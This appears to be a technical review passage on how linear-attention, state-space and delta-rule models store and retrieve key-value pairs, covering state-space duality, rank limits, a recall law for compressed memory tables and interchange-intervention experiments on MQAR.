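Softmax attention has a lower-triangular matrix of the same shape, and its weights also start from $q_t^\top k_i$. It exponentiates these dot products and normalises each row, whereas the recurrence multiplies them by a product of decays. The recurrence computes its outputs by updating $S_t$, so it never builds its matrix, which would have about half a million nonzero entries for 1,000 tokens.

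### State-space duality and hidden attention

Katharopoulos and colleagues argued that any transformer layer that attends only to current and earlier tokens is a recurrent network, even if it uses softmax. The exponential $\exp(q^\top k)$ equals the sum $1 + q^\top k + (q^\top k)^2/2 + \dots$, and each power is a dot product between longer vectors whose entries are products of the original entries. Softmax attention is therefore linear attention with transformed keys and queries, plus a running total for the normalisation. But the sum has infinitely many terms, so the transformed vectors and the recurrent state would need infinitely many entries, and the paper called an exact linear version of softmax infeasible for that reason.

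Schlag and colleagues described the state as the weights of a small network. A larger network, whose weights stay fixed after training, updates the small network's weights at every token. Running the small network on a query retrieves a value.

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, reached the equivalence from the state-space side. A state-space layer updates $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and outputs $C_t^\top h_t$. Unrolled, the weight of input $i$ in output $t$ is

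$$C_t^\top A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{i+1} B_i$$

If every $A_t$ is a number $a_t$ times the identity matrix, these numbers factor out, leaving $(a_t\cdots a_{i+1})\,C_t^\top B_i$. This is the formula for $W_{ti}$ above, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_i$ as the key and $x_i$ as the value. Dao and Gu called this state-space duality. They describe masked attention without the softmax as a function, and the attention-style calculation and the recurrence as two algorithms for computing it.

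Dao and Gu used the duality to design an algorithm suited to graphics processors, which handle the large matrix multiplications in attention better than step-by-step recurrences. The algorithm cuts a sequence into blocks, computes the weights within each block as attention would, and uses the recurrence to carry the state from one block to the next. The resulting layer, the core of Mamba-2, ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's and could therefore use a much larger state.

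Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the original Mamba, which has a separate decay for every state entry. Each channel then has its own weight matrix, which is the sum of $N$ matrices, one for each entry in the channel's state. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer where a comparable transformer has 3 heads, so it has 128 times as many weight matrices, without counting the $N$ parts of each separately. Each weight combines a query from the reading position, a key from the writing position, and a history term that depends on every token in between. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf used these matrices to make heatmaps of which parts of an image a model relied on, and the heatmaps scored about as well as those from transformers of similar size.

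### One update with different gates

More recent work puts most of the recurrent designs into a single equation. In the version that Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026) use in *MuonSSM*, the update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t\,\eta\, k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t\, v_t k_t^\top$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes, and $\eta$ switches on the delta rule's correction.

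| Model | $\alpha_t$ | $\beta_t$ | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | from the input | 1 | 0 |
| DeltaNet | 1 | from the input | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet (delta rule with a forget gate) | from the input | from the input | 1 |
| LongHorn | 1 | from the input, capped so that a write cannot overshoot | 1 |

Other papers use the same scheme with finer gates. *Gated DeltaNet-2*, for example, has separate gates for erasing and writing. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it in a notation common to the whole family. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) fits softmax attention into its general formula as well.

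The value of $\eta$ determines the objective that each write optimizes. With $\eta = 0$, each write is a gradient step that increases the agreement between the new value and what the state returns for the new key. *FG²-GDN* (2026) describes this objective as unbounded, since a larger state can always agree more strongly. With $\eta = 1$, the objective is the delta rule's squared error, which reaches zero once the state returns the right value. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) also divides the models this way, grouping Mamba-2 and its successor Mamba-3 under the first objective and the DeltaNet models under the second.

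Delta-rule models also unroll into a weighted sum, but the weights are more complicated. The weight on value $i$ at query $t$ is

$$\beta_i\, k_i^\top (I-\beta_{i+1}k_{i+1}k_{i+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, q_t$$

These factors are matrices, so their order matters. Suppose a model stores a pair with key (1, 0), then writes two more pairs at full strength, with keys (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), before the query (0.6, 0.8) arrives. The first pair gets a weight of 0.3 if the later two arrive in that order and −0.1 if they arrive in the reverse order. With a forget gate, the factors are plain numbers, so swapping two tokens between the stored pair and the query never changes the weight.

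Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, uses this difference to classify architectures. Models whose state splits into independently decaying coordinates exactly match linear attention with a decay mask, provided their coefficients depend only on the current token. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and the related RWKV-7 fall outside this class. Softmax attention is not a fixed-state model, because its stored history grows.

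### The rank of the weight matrix

In the shared form, exact recall requires each query to put weight one on its own value and zero on the others. If a sequence lists $m$ key-value pairs with different keys and then queries each key once, the block of the weight matrix with a row for each query and a column for each value must therefore be an identity matrix, possibly with its rows reordered. This block has rank $m$, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others.

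In linear attention, any block of the weight matrix on or below the diagonal is the product of a list of queries and a list of keys. If keys have $d$ entries, the block's rank is at most $d$. Decay doesn't raise this limit, because within the block it only rescales whole rows and columns. A head with 16-dimensional keys therefore cannot do an exact lookup over 17 different keys. Schlag and colleagues described the same limit geometrically, noting that a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular keys. Dao and Gu proved a general version for state-space models with $N$ state entries per channel, in which every block on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. They also showed that any matrix with this property is the weight matrix of some state-space model of that size.

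*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives a small example of a recall limit that also applies to the delta rule. A model stores three pairs with unit-length keys, and the first key equals the sum of the other two. The right answer is No for the first key and Yes for the others. Reading is linear, so the model's preference for Yes over No on the first query is the sum of its preferences on the other two. If it gets those two right, the sum is positive and it wrongly answers Yes to the first. The model therefore can't get all three right, whatever rule wrote its state. Plain linear attention gets two wrong, while Mamba-2 and DeltaNet with suitable gates get only one wrong. So models that share the update equation can still differ in recall, but the same limit applies to all of them.

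Softmax attention, with scores multiplied by 10, puts at least 98% of the weight on the right pair for all three queries. It is not bound by the rank limit because exponentiating each entry of a matrix can raise the matrix's rank. For example, 100 keys spaced evenly around a unit circle have two coordinates each, so their matrix of dot products has rank 2. Multiplying those dot products by 2,700 before the softmax puts 99% of the weight on the right key. This is equivalent to giving each query and key a length of about 52.

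The rank limit applies only to exact lookup. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single delta-rule layer that recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs with a state of roughly 130,000 entries. A state of that size has about 360 key dimensions as one square head, or about 1,000 in total if split evenly among eight. The number of pairs recalled can far exceed the rank because the right token only has to score highest, so the other values can keep some weight.

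### How sharply the weights pick one key

Suppose a query scores 1.0 with the matching key and 0.3 with each of nine others. Linear attention, normalised so that the weights add up to one, gives the match

$$\frac{1.0}{1.0 + 9\times 0.3} = 0.27$$

so 73% of the output comes from wrong values. Softmax with an inverse temperature of 10, which means multiplying the scores by 10 before exponentiating, gives it

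$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 9e^{3}} = 0.99$$

Multiplying the scores by 10 doesn't change the weights in linear attention, because the factor cancels in normalization. Adding keys widens the gap between linear and softmax attention at first. With 99 wrong keys, the matching key gets 3% of the weight under linear attention and 92% under softmax. With 1,000 wrong keys, the softmax share also falls, to 52%, and restoring it requires a higher inverse temperature.

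A linear layer can sharpen its weights by transforming the keys and queries. In the ten-key example, squaring the scores raises the matching key's weight from 27% to 55%, and taking the fourth power raises it to 93%. Finite transformations can compute both powers exactly, as Katharopoulos and colleagues noted for polynomials in general, but the state grows quickly. With 16-dimensional keys and values, plain linear attention needs 256 entries, while the standard construction needs 4,096 for squares and about a million for fourth powers.

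Dao and Gu tested several transformations that imitate the exponential with less computation, using language models of about 130 million parameters. None improved much on using no transformation. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 11.58 without one, 11.57 with the best imitation and 12.21 with the worst. But these tests measured general text prediction, where recall accounts for only a small share of tokens, so they don't show whether sharper weights would help lookup. Lindqvist and Orvieto cite smoother attention as one reason retrieval may be harder for linear models to learn.

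### A shared form and shared steps

Very different systems can be written as attention. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applied the same rewriting to ordinary image classifiers and a small LSTM. Gradient descent builds a layer's weights by adding outer products of inputs and error signals, so the trained layer's output is a weighted sum over its training examples, with weights computed from dot products. This helps trace a prediction back to training data, but it doesn't mean that an image classifier works as a lookup system.

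Rochau shows that if keys and queries can depend on everything read so far, any recurrence of this kind with invertible updates can be rewritten as a plain running sum with no decay or erasure. For the forget gate, this means multiplying each query by all the decays up to its position and dividing each key by all the decays up to its own. The outputs stay the same in exact arithmetic. But with a constant decay of 0.9, the keys grow by a factor of about $10^{45}$ over 1,000 tokens, beyond the range of 32-bit numbers. Rochau therefore treats the classes as descriptions of architectures, not as proof that models in different classes compute different functions.

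A more general equation doesn't guarantee better recall. Mamba-2's recurrence is slightly more restricted than Mamba's because each head uses a single decay. But Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 did much better on MQAR even with the same state size ($N = 16$), and they didn't know which of the other changes to the block was responsible.

The weight matrix also doesn't show how the keys got their content. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, a transformer's induction head and a single Mamba block with a short convolution can both put almost all their weight at the final C on position 4, where the 3 is. Their rows of weights look the same, although the transformer uses induction and the Mamba block uses direct retrieval. An interchange intervention could distinguish them by replacing the vector that enters the retrieving layer at position 4 with one from an input where a different key came before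 the 3. The transformer would then lose the answer, while the Mamba block would still find it.

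## The case that recurrent models store pairs in a compressed table

Koren and colleagues trained single-layer Mamba models on MQAR, removed components until recall failed, and worked out what the remaining weights compute. In their account, the layer writes each value into a table under the token that came before it. The table is far smaller than one with a separate column for every possible key, so pairs overlap. The team used the size of the overlaps to derive a formula for how often a model of a given size will answer correctly.

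### The circuit with a full-size table

Koren and colleagues use a simplified layer with no gate, decay or nonlinearity, only a short convolution followed by the running sum of linear attention. They begin with an impractically large version in which every token has its own coordinate. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, each token vector $x_t$ has $V$ entries, all zero except one, and the model's width $D$ and state size $N$ both equal $V$.

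The input projection makes two copies of the current token's vector. The convolution, which is two tokens long, leaves one copy alone and replaces the other with the previous token, so at each position the layer holds the pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$. The write vector $B_t$ then picks out the previous token and the read vector $C_t$ picks out the current one. The layer adds the outer product of the pair and the write vector to its state, multiplies the state by the read vector, and keeps only the half of the result that came from current tokens:

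$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,(x_{\tau-1}^\top x_t)$$

In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the layer writes 3 under C at the fourth position. At the final C, the product $x_{\tau-1}^\top x_t$ is 1 for that entry and 0 for all the others, so the output is exactly 3. The layer also writes C under 2 and F under 3, because it stores every neighbouring pair, but entries under digits don't affect a query for a letter. A single layer can therefore retrieve values directly and without error as long as the keys are distinct.

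The state is large, with $2V \times V$ entries, or about two million for a vocabulary of 1,024. Half of them store copies of the previous token that never reach the output.

### Fitting the table into a smaller state

Practical models have $D$ and $N$ well below $V$, so the table can't have a column for every key. The compressed circuit follows the same steps with shorter vectors. A matrix $E$ turns each token into a value code of $D$ numbers, and a second matrix turns that into the token's key code of $N$ numbers. With fewer dimensions than tokens, the codes can't all be perpendicular.

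The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma shows that a linear map can compress a large set of vectors into far fewer dimensions while changing their dot products only slightly. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. For $V$ tokens, $4\ln V/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to keep the overlap between any two token vectors below $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a vocabulary of 1,024 needs 111 dimensions and one of 2,048 needs 122. A random matrix usually comes close to this.

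Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, which finds an item by computing a short code from its key. Here the code is a list of $N$ numbers, and all the pairs share the same cells.

Interference enters when the model reads the table. It compares what comes out with every token in the vocabulary, and the score of a candidate answer $p$ for the query $q$ is

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{n} (\text{overlap of value } n \text{ with } p)\times(\text{overlap of key } n \text{ with } q)$$

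For the right pair and the right candidate, both overlaps are about 1. For any other pair, random codes make the overlaps small, typically $1/\sqrt{D}$ and $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.125 and 0.25 for $D = 64$ and $N = 16$. Each unrelated pair therefore adds an error of about 0.03, positive or negative. Because errors of opposite sign cancel, the total is only about 0.125 for 16 pairs and 0.5 for 256. The right pair also adds an error of about 0.125, however many pairs there are, because its value overlaps a little with every wrong candidate.

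A guarantee for every possible input has to cover the case where all the errors add up in the same direction. For 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024, the paper's worst-case condition requires $D$ and $N$ of about 2,900 each, more than the 1,024 that the full-size table needs, so the average-case result is the useful one.

### The recall law

On average, the right answer scores 1 plus some noise and every wrong answer scores only noise. The variance of the noise is roughly $N_f/(ND)$ from the $N_f$ stored pairs plus $1/D$ from the overlap between values. Among $V$ candidates, the largest noise value is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations above zero, and the right answer has to beat it. This gives

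$$p = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{a N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $D$ the model's width, $N$ the number of state entries per channel, $N_f$ the number of pairs in the context and $V$ the vocabulary size. The constant $a$ measures how much interference each pair causes. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. The first square root is the signal divided by the noise.

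For $N = 16$, $D = 64$, $V = 1{,}024$ and $a = 1$, the second term is 3.72. With 16 pairs, the first term is $\sqrt{1024/32} = 5.66$, so $p = \Phi(1.93)$, or about 0.97. With 64 pairs, the first term falls to 3.58 and $p$ falls to 0.44. With 128 pairs, $p$ is 0.15.

The constant $a$ depends on the task and on training:

| Pairs | One query, trained ($a = 1$) | Several queries, trained ($a = 5/4$) | One query, fixed random codes ($a = 2$) |
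|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 128 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With fixed random codes, the useless entries (C under 2, F under 3) cause as much interference as the real pairs, which doubles $a$. Training can remove this interference by putting keys and values in perpendicular subspaces, so that querying a key retrieves nothing stored under a value. In MQAR, random padding separates the queries, and when a value token follows a query, the layer stores the two as if they were a real pair. By the average query, the context has about one accidental pair for every four real ones, which makes $a$ about 5/4.

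Under this law, the required state grows slowly with vocabulary size. For 99% accuracy, $ND$ must be about 37 times $N_f + N$ with 1,024 tokens and about 49 times with 50,000, so a vocabulary nearly fifty times larger needs a third more state. The law uses a rough estimate of the largest noise value. A more exact expression in the same derivation gives 3.1 standard deviations for 1,024 candidates instead of 3.7, which would raise the prediction for 64 pairs from 0.44 to 0.68. Koren and colleagues keep the simpler term and report that trained linear models follow the resulting law closely.

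They also prove a lower bound on state size for any recurrent model. If the state has $S$ entries of $b$ bits and the model answers correctly with probability $1-\delta$, then

$$bS \ge (1-\delta)\,N_f \log_2(V/2) - 1$$

The argument is the same as for index lookup, and the logarithm contains $V/2$ because only half of the vocabulary can serve as values. The bound and the circuit's requirement for $ND$ both grow as $N_f \log V$, so no other design could work with a state that grows more slowly.

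The constants in the bound and the recall law are far apart, however. The model in the example has $2ND = 2{,}048$ state entries. At 16 bits per entry and 90% accuracy, the bound allows about 4,000 pairs, eight times the number of keys in the vocabulary, while the recall law allows about 25. Even at one bit per entry, the bound would allow about 250 pairs. This gap helps explain why small recurrent models fail at far fewer pairs than the bit-counting limit allows.

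Part of the loss comes from building the table as a plain sum. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) calculated that, for large $d$, the best possible $d \times d$ matrix can recall all of $p$ associations as long as $p \ln p / d^2$ stays below 1/2. They studied facts stored in trained weights, but the reading step is the same. At that same load, by the recall law, a plain sum of outer products gets only half of its answers right. According to Giorlandino and colleagues, the optimised matrix raises each correct score just above its strongest competitor, whereas the correct scores from a plain sum vary widely. A recurrent layer can't optimise its table this way, because it writes each pair before it has seen the later ones. The delta rule partly makes up for this by correcting each write for what the table already returns.

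### Evidence from trained models

The circuit could solve the task, but training might find a different solution. Inspecting individual weight matrices can't show which one it found, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, rotating the vectors in one matrix and undoing the rotation in the next changes both matrices but not the output.

Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the matrices together, which cancels the rotations. One product measures how strongly each possible stored token matches each possible query token. It has four blocks, because the stored position and the querying position each contain a current token and a previous one. The circuit needs only the block that compares the stored previous token with the current query, and in a trained linear model only this block had entries clearly different from zero. The product that links stored tokens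 to outputs also had one active block, the one for the stored current token. The pattern inside the active blocks was more complicated than the diagonal in the construction. Koren and colleagues attribute this to the separation between keys and values.

They then looked at the state after the model had read a list of pairs. The table looked like random numbers. When they multiplied it by the learned output weights on one side and the learned query weights on the other, it expanded into a $V \times V$ grid with high entries where the context paired a key with a value and entries near zero elsewhere. Recovering the pattern took both multiplications, so the layer spreads each pair over all $N$ columns instead of giving each key its own column.

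A third test removed components one at a time and retrained the model each time. The task had 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 128, with $D = 64$ and $N = 16$. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 without decay, the gate, or the nonlinearity, and with the convolution cut from four tokens to two. Cutting the convolution to one token, which is equivalent to removing it, lowered accuracy to 0.06, or about 1/16. Koren and colleagues explain that such a model still has the 16 values in its state but has no record of which key each belonged to, so it guesses among them. The experiment shows that a one-layer model can solve this task without the gate. It can't show whether a full Mamba block, which has a gate, uses it.

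To test the recall law, they trained simplified models over grids of $D$ and $N$, with several hundred combinations per grid. Doubling $D$ and halving $N$ left accuracy about the same, as the law predicts, and when they plotted accuracy against the law's first term, the points fell close to a single curve. In a larger test, they fixed $D$ at 150 and $N$ at 75 and used vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and contexts of up to 4,000. Vocabulary had a stronger effect than the law predicts, with fitted slopes of 1.18 to 1.56 on a scale where the predicted slope is 1.

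Each point in these grids is the best of three to five training runs. Using the best run is suitable for measuring what a model can store, but it hides the runs that failed to learn. For one grid of full Mamba models, the paper also shows all five runs separately. The boundary between success and failure was in about the same place in each run, though scattered failures occurred in different cells.

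### More layers, more heads and repeated keys

Adding layers has the same effect on the recall law as enlarging the state. With $\Lambda$ layers, $N$ becomes $\Lambda N$ in the formula:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda ND}{aN_f + \Lambda N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so every layer receives the original tokens along with the partial answers from the layers below. The partial answers are values, which occupy a separate subspace from the keys, so a later layer can ignore them and do its own lookup with its own key codes. The model adds up the results of these lookups. On MQAR, one layer with $N = 12$, two with $N = 6$, three with $N = 4$ and four with $N = 3$ all reached an accuracy of about 0.38.

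Heads are more complicated, because they can share their keys, queries or values. In Mamba-2, each head holds a slice of the value vector and all heads use the same key and query codes. Koren and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a single head. They also analysed the alternatives, and the formula gives the following accuracies for $D = 64$, $N = 16$, four heads, 64 pairs, one query and a vocabulary of 1,024:

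| Arrangement of heads | Equivalent single head | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared keys and queries, separate values (Mamba-2) | $D = 64$, $N = 16$ | 0.44 |
| One shared value, with separate keys or separate queries | $D = 16$, $N = 16$ | 0.03 |
| Everything separate | at most $D = 64$, $N = 64$ | at most 0.97 |

A model that shares one value must compress it into a quarter of the width. In the proof for fully separate heads, every head stores the whole value vector, so the total state is also four times larger, and the model needs more trainable weights. The experiments ranked the arrangements in the same order. Dao and Gu's tests on ordinary text partly agree, since sharing values gave worse predictions than the arrangement in Mamba-2.

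When keys repeat, adding a layer can help even if the total state stays the same size. In another experiment, each key appeared several times with different values, and the model had to return the latest. A single linear layer without decay got about $1/N_k$ of the answers right when each key had $N_k$ values, because it stored every value in the same place with equal weight. Two layers with the same total state solved the problem. Koren and colleagues explain that the first layer can read the old value and the second can write the difference between the new value and the old one, which amounts to a delta rule built from two plain sums.

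### Other ways to lay out the memory

A different layout from the compressed table would also work. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) had already proved in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* that one Mamba layer without a gate can solve MQAR exactly. Their layer gives each possible key its own column of the state, so $N$ equals the number of possible keys, $\kappa$. It compresses the values but not the keys.

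The convolution in this construction also filters the input. Key vectors have twice the magnitude of value vectors, and the layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x_{t-1} + 2x_t - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When a value follows a key, both appear in the output with strength 1. When a key follows a value, the value contributes $1 - 1 = 0$, so the layer never stores the useless value-key pair.

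Giving each key its own column takes far more state than trained models need. A vocabulary of 512 keys would require $N = 512$, but Koren and colleagues trained a single layer with $N = 32$ and $D = 64$ that solved a task with 512 possible keys. Their projection of the trained state is also evidence against this layout, because with one column per key, expanding the values alone would have been enough to reveal the pairs.

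For Mamba-2, Huang and colleagues state a much smaller requirement, with $N$ proportional to $\log \kappa$ and width proportional to $\log \kappa + \log V$. Mamba-2 has separate convolutions for the input, write and read vectors, so it can shift only the write vector by one token and store a clean value under it. But the requirement can't hold for large $\kappa$ with a fixed number of bits per entry, because the lower bound above requires the state to grow in proportion to the number of pairs. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma limits each overlap separately, but more pairs mean more overlaps to add up.

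Their experiments don't test the difference between a logarithmic state and one with a column for each key, because the two are about the same size in the range they tried. They trained models with $\kappa$ = 4 to 32 keys and set $N$ to $8\ln\kappa$ for Mamba-2, which is larger than $\kappa$ for 4, 8 and 16 keys and about 28 for 32 keys. When they took the best of seven runs, the theoretical sizes predicted reasonably well which models solved the task for all three designs they tried, and Mamba-2 needed the smallest width.

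The third design replaced Mamba's state-space layer with S4D, an older layer whose write and read vectors don't depend on the input. It can still solve MQAR, because the gate does the lookup. The convolution turns each key-value combination into its own code, the state adds up the codes, and at query time the gate keeps only the part of the output that belongs to the queried key. This solution needs a large width, proportional to $\kappa \log V$, but it shows that Mamba's parts can perform recall in more than one way.

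Huang and colleagues also propose a one-layer solution for repeated keys. In ordinary Mamba, each channel has its own step size, so erasing old information in a channel affects what is stored there for every key. They gave each state column its own step size. A large step then erases the old value under one key, and a step near zero keeps the others intact. On a task where any token can be a key and the latest match counts, trained models with this change matched or beat ordinary Mamba at every size they tried.

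*HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) makes the table more explicit. HiPPO, an older framework from which several state-space models descend, summarises a signal's past as the coefficients of a set of polynomials. Goffinet and colleagues added a separate memory in which each channel is a curve over addresses from 0 to 1, described by 32 coefficients. The model computes a write address and a read address from the HiPPO state. A write makes the smallest change to the coefficients that moves the curve to the new value at the write address, which is the delta rule again.

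The polynomials alone determine how much a write at one address shifts the value at another, so this interference can be calculated. In training, the model learned to space its addresses so that stored pairs hardly affected each other. It answered every query correctly on a task with five pairs and 12 possible keys, while an LSTM, an S4D model and a transformer with about the same number of parameters got about 33%. The comparison with the transformer is weak evidence, because further runs showed that transformers need positional information and more depth for this task. With 32 coefficients, the memory can have at most 32 addresses that don't interfere with each other at all.

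The memory didn't help with ordinary text. On character-level prediction of Wikipedia articles, the model's perplexity was 20.41, compared with 5.54 for Mamba and 6.80 for a HiPPO model without the associative memory. Goffinet and colleagues suggest that continuous addresses are poorly suited to predicting language.

### From the simplified layer to Mamba

The proofs of the recall law cover only the simplified linear layer. Koren and colleagues also trained full Mamba models on MQAR and found that the same curve fits if they set $a$ by hand to 5/8, half its value for the linear model. In the formula, halving $a$ has the same effect as doubling $N$, so the full model behaves like a linear one with twice the state. For 64 pairs in the example above, halving $a$ raises the predicted accuracy from 0.32 to 0.71. Koren and colleagues do not establish which of the gate, the nonlinearity and the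 decay is responsible.

Ignoring decay is probably harmless when the task is to keep everything. Huang and colleagues trained Mamba to remember the token at one fixed position in a sequence of random tokens. With longer sequences, the learned decay factors moved towards 1, which preserves the state. Before the target position, they were mostly near 0, which erased tokens irrelevant to the task. Real text contains material to keep and material to discard, and the recall law has no term for choosing between them.

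The disjoint sets of keys and values also make the task easier than text. A model can learn which tokens are keys and give them their own subspace, which lowers $a$ from 2 to 1. A fixed division of the vocabulary can't separate keys from values if any token can be either, as in Okpekpe and Orvieto's version of MQAR.

Koren and colleagues tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, without training them on recall. Each prompt listed random pairs such as "gmcamfhj=91471" and ended with one of the keys. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew. The largest model did best, but accuracy didn't consistently rise with size among the smaller ones. These results match the direction of the law, but the paper doesn't fit the formula to them. The two-token circuit couldn't solve this task by itself, because an equals sign separates each key from its value and a random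 string of eight letters usually takes several tokens.

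## What interventions show in small models trained on recall

Koren and colleagues reverse-engineered single-layer models, in which one layer has to do the entire lookup. A two-layer model can split the work between its layers, as transformers do, or do it all in one. Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained seven kinds of small model on the same recall task and used interchange interventions to find which procedure each had learned. They first posted the study in May 2025. The current version, from January 2026, adds experiments inside Mamba's layers that changed their account of how Mamba does the task.

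### Seven designs, one task

Each training sequence contains 32 random key-value pairs, a divider token and a single query. Keys and values come from separate sets that total 8,192 tokens. The loss is computed only on the answer, and training makes 16 passes over 100,032 sequences. The main experiments use models with two layers and widths from 16 to 256. Each layer has a sequence mixer, which moves information between tokens, and, except in Mamba, a small feed-forward network.

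The designs differ mainly in the mixer. One uses softmax attention. Based, from Simran Arora's group, has a short convolution in the first layer and linear attention in the second, with a feature map that approximates the softmax's exponential. Mamba and DeltaNet work as described earlier. H3 is an older state-space design with gates, and Hyena and BaseConv are gated convolutions of the kind *Zoology* examined. Aryaman Arora's group calls the six designs without softmax attention state-space models, which is a loose use of the term, but all six aim to avoid the computation that softmax attention requires.

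The group tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 and kept the best model for each design and width. They trained about 200 models per experiment across seven designs and five widths, so they can have tried only about six learning rates for each combination.

### Corrupting a key and restoring one vector

Take the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C again, where the answer is 3. The corrupted version changes the first C to some other key, say B:

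A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C

The 3 is still in the list, but nothing connects it to C any more. In every design, this interchange intervention restored one original vector at a time at the input to the second layer, and the probability of 3 was measured each time.

Recovery of the answer at the value's position (the 3) indicates induction, and recovery at the query's position (the final C) indicates direct retrieval by the first layer. Recovery at the key's position (the first C) indicates that the first layer moved nothing useful and the second layer did the whole lookup. Arora and colleagues count that as direct retrieval too.

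For the widest models, the probabilities of the correct answer, in percent, were:

| Model (width 256) | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
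| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each architecture recovers completely at one position and not at all elsewhere. That position is the value for attention and Based, and the query for Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena. Scores after corruption are close to the roughly 3% that a model would get by guessing among the 32 listed values.

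It helps to express the effect as a share of what the corruption destroyed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, warns that a score of this kind means little when the denominator is small. The denominator is 0.4 percentage points for H3 and 0.7 for BaseConv. BaseConv's outputs hardly depend on the key, so it isn't retrieving the answer, and the intervention can't reveal a retrieval mechanism.

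Accuracy also depended on width. At width 16 the best model, Based, reached only 21.8%. At width 32 attention reached 100%, Based 92.0%, Mamba 74.4% and DeltaNet 66.7%. Based peaked at 98.9% at width 128. The position that restored the answer was the same at every width, except in Mamba at width 32. There, restoring the vector at the key raised the answer's probability from 3.2% to 70.9%, a 95% recovery, while restoring it at the query did almost nothing. This model did the whole lookup in its second layer.

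### Checking the verdict by changing the number of layers

Recovery at the query shows that the query's vector contains what the second layer needs, which may not be the answer itself. The first layer might only have found the position of the matching key, leaving the second layer to fetch the token after it.

If a two-layer Mamba completes the lookup in one layer, removing the other should not reduce its accuracy, and it didn't. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba answered 96.25% of test queries correctly, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version. Hyena was also slightly better with one layer (31.56% against 29.69%). Attention failed with one layer, and so did Based, whose one-layer version is the same model as BaseConv.

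In three-layer models, the group intervened on each mixer's output at the query position. Mamba and Hyena usually did the lookup in the first layer, however many layers followed. Some Mamba models used the last layer instead, but none used the middle one. Attention and Based mostly used the second layer, as the induction circuit predicts, although the third also contributed in some three-layer models.

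The group also compared the designs with and without position embeddings, which are learned vectors that encode each token's position. They had mistakenly trained every design with these embeddings, which were meant only for attention. Without them, attention's accuracy at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62%. A head that has to find the token just before the current one needs information about token order. The other designs generally did worse with position embeddings, presumably because a recurrence or a convolution already processes tokens in order.

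Arora and colleagues suggest that the procedure explains the scores. They cite the proof by Jelassi and colleagues as showing that direct retrieval in state-space models has lower capacity than induction. They seem to misread the proof, or at least read too much into it. It limits any model with a fixed-size state, regardless of which layer binds the pairs, and Based did nearly as well as attention even though it also has a fixed-size state.

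Limited storage also doesn't explain why Mamba missed 9% of the answers, and something in training seems a likelier cause. If these models had Mamba's usual 16 state entries per channel, the recall law of Koren and colleagues predicts accuracy above 99.9% for one layer of width 256 with 32 pairs and this vocabulary. The one-layer Mamba also did better with half the total state.

### The convolution

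Based and Mamba both use a short convolution, so the experiments varied its length in Mamba. Recall still worked when the convolution was shortened from four tokens to three or two. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when it was cut to one token or removed, because the convolution no longer gave the layer access to the previous token.

The Based model showed the same threshold. It also failed when the group replaced its short convolution with one as long as the sequence. The longer filter also covers the previous token, so the model could in principle have learned to use it, but may again have failed to learn this. A short convolution is not enough on its own, since Hyena also has one and scored only 29.9%.

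None of the Mamba variants recovered when the group restored the vector at the value's position before the second layer. So the convolution mattered, but intervening between layers didn't reveal its effect. An earlier version of the study stopped there because the fast Mamba code ran as a single compiled operation, and the experimenters couldn't access its intermediate results. For the current version, they loaded the trained weights into a slower implementation in ordinary PyTorch, confirmed that it performed the same, and intervened on the convolution's output.

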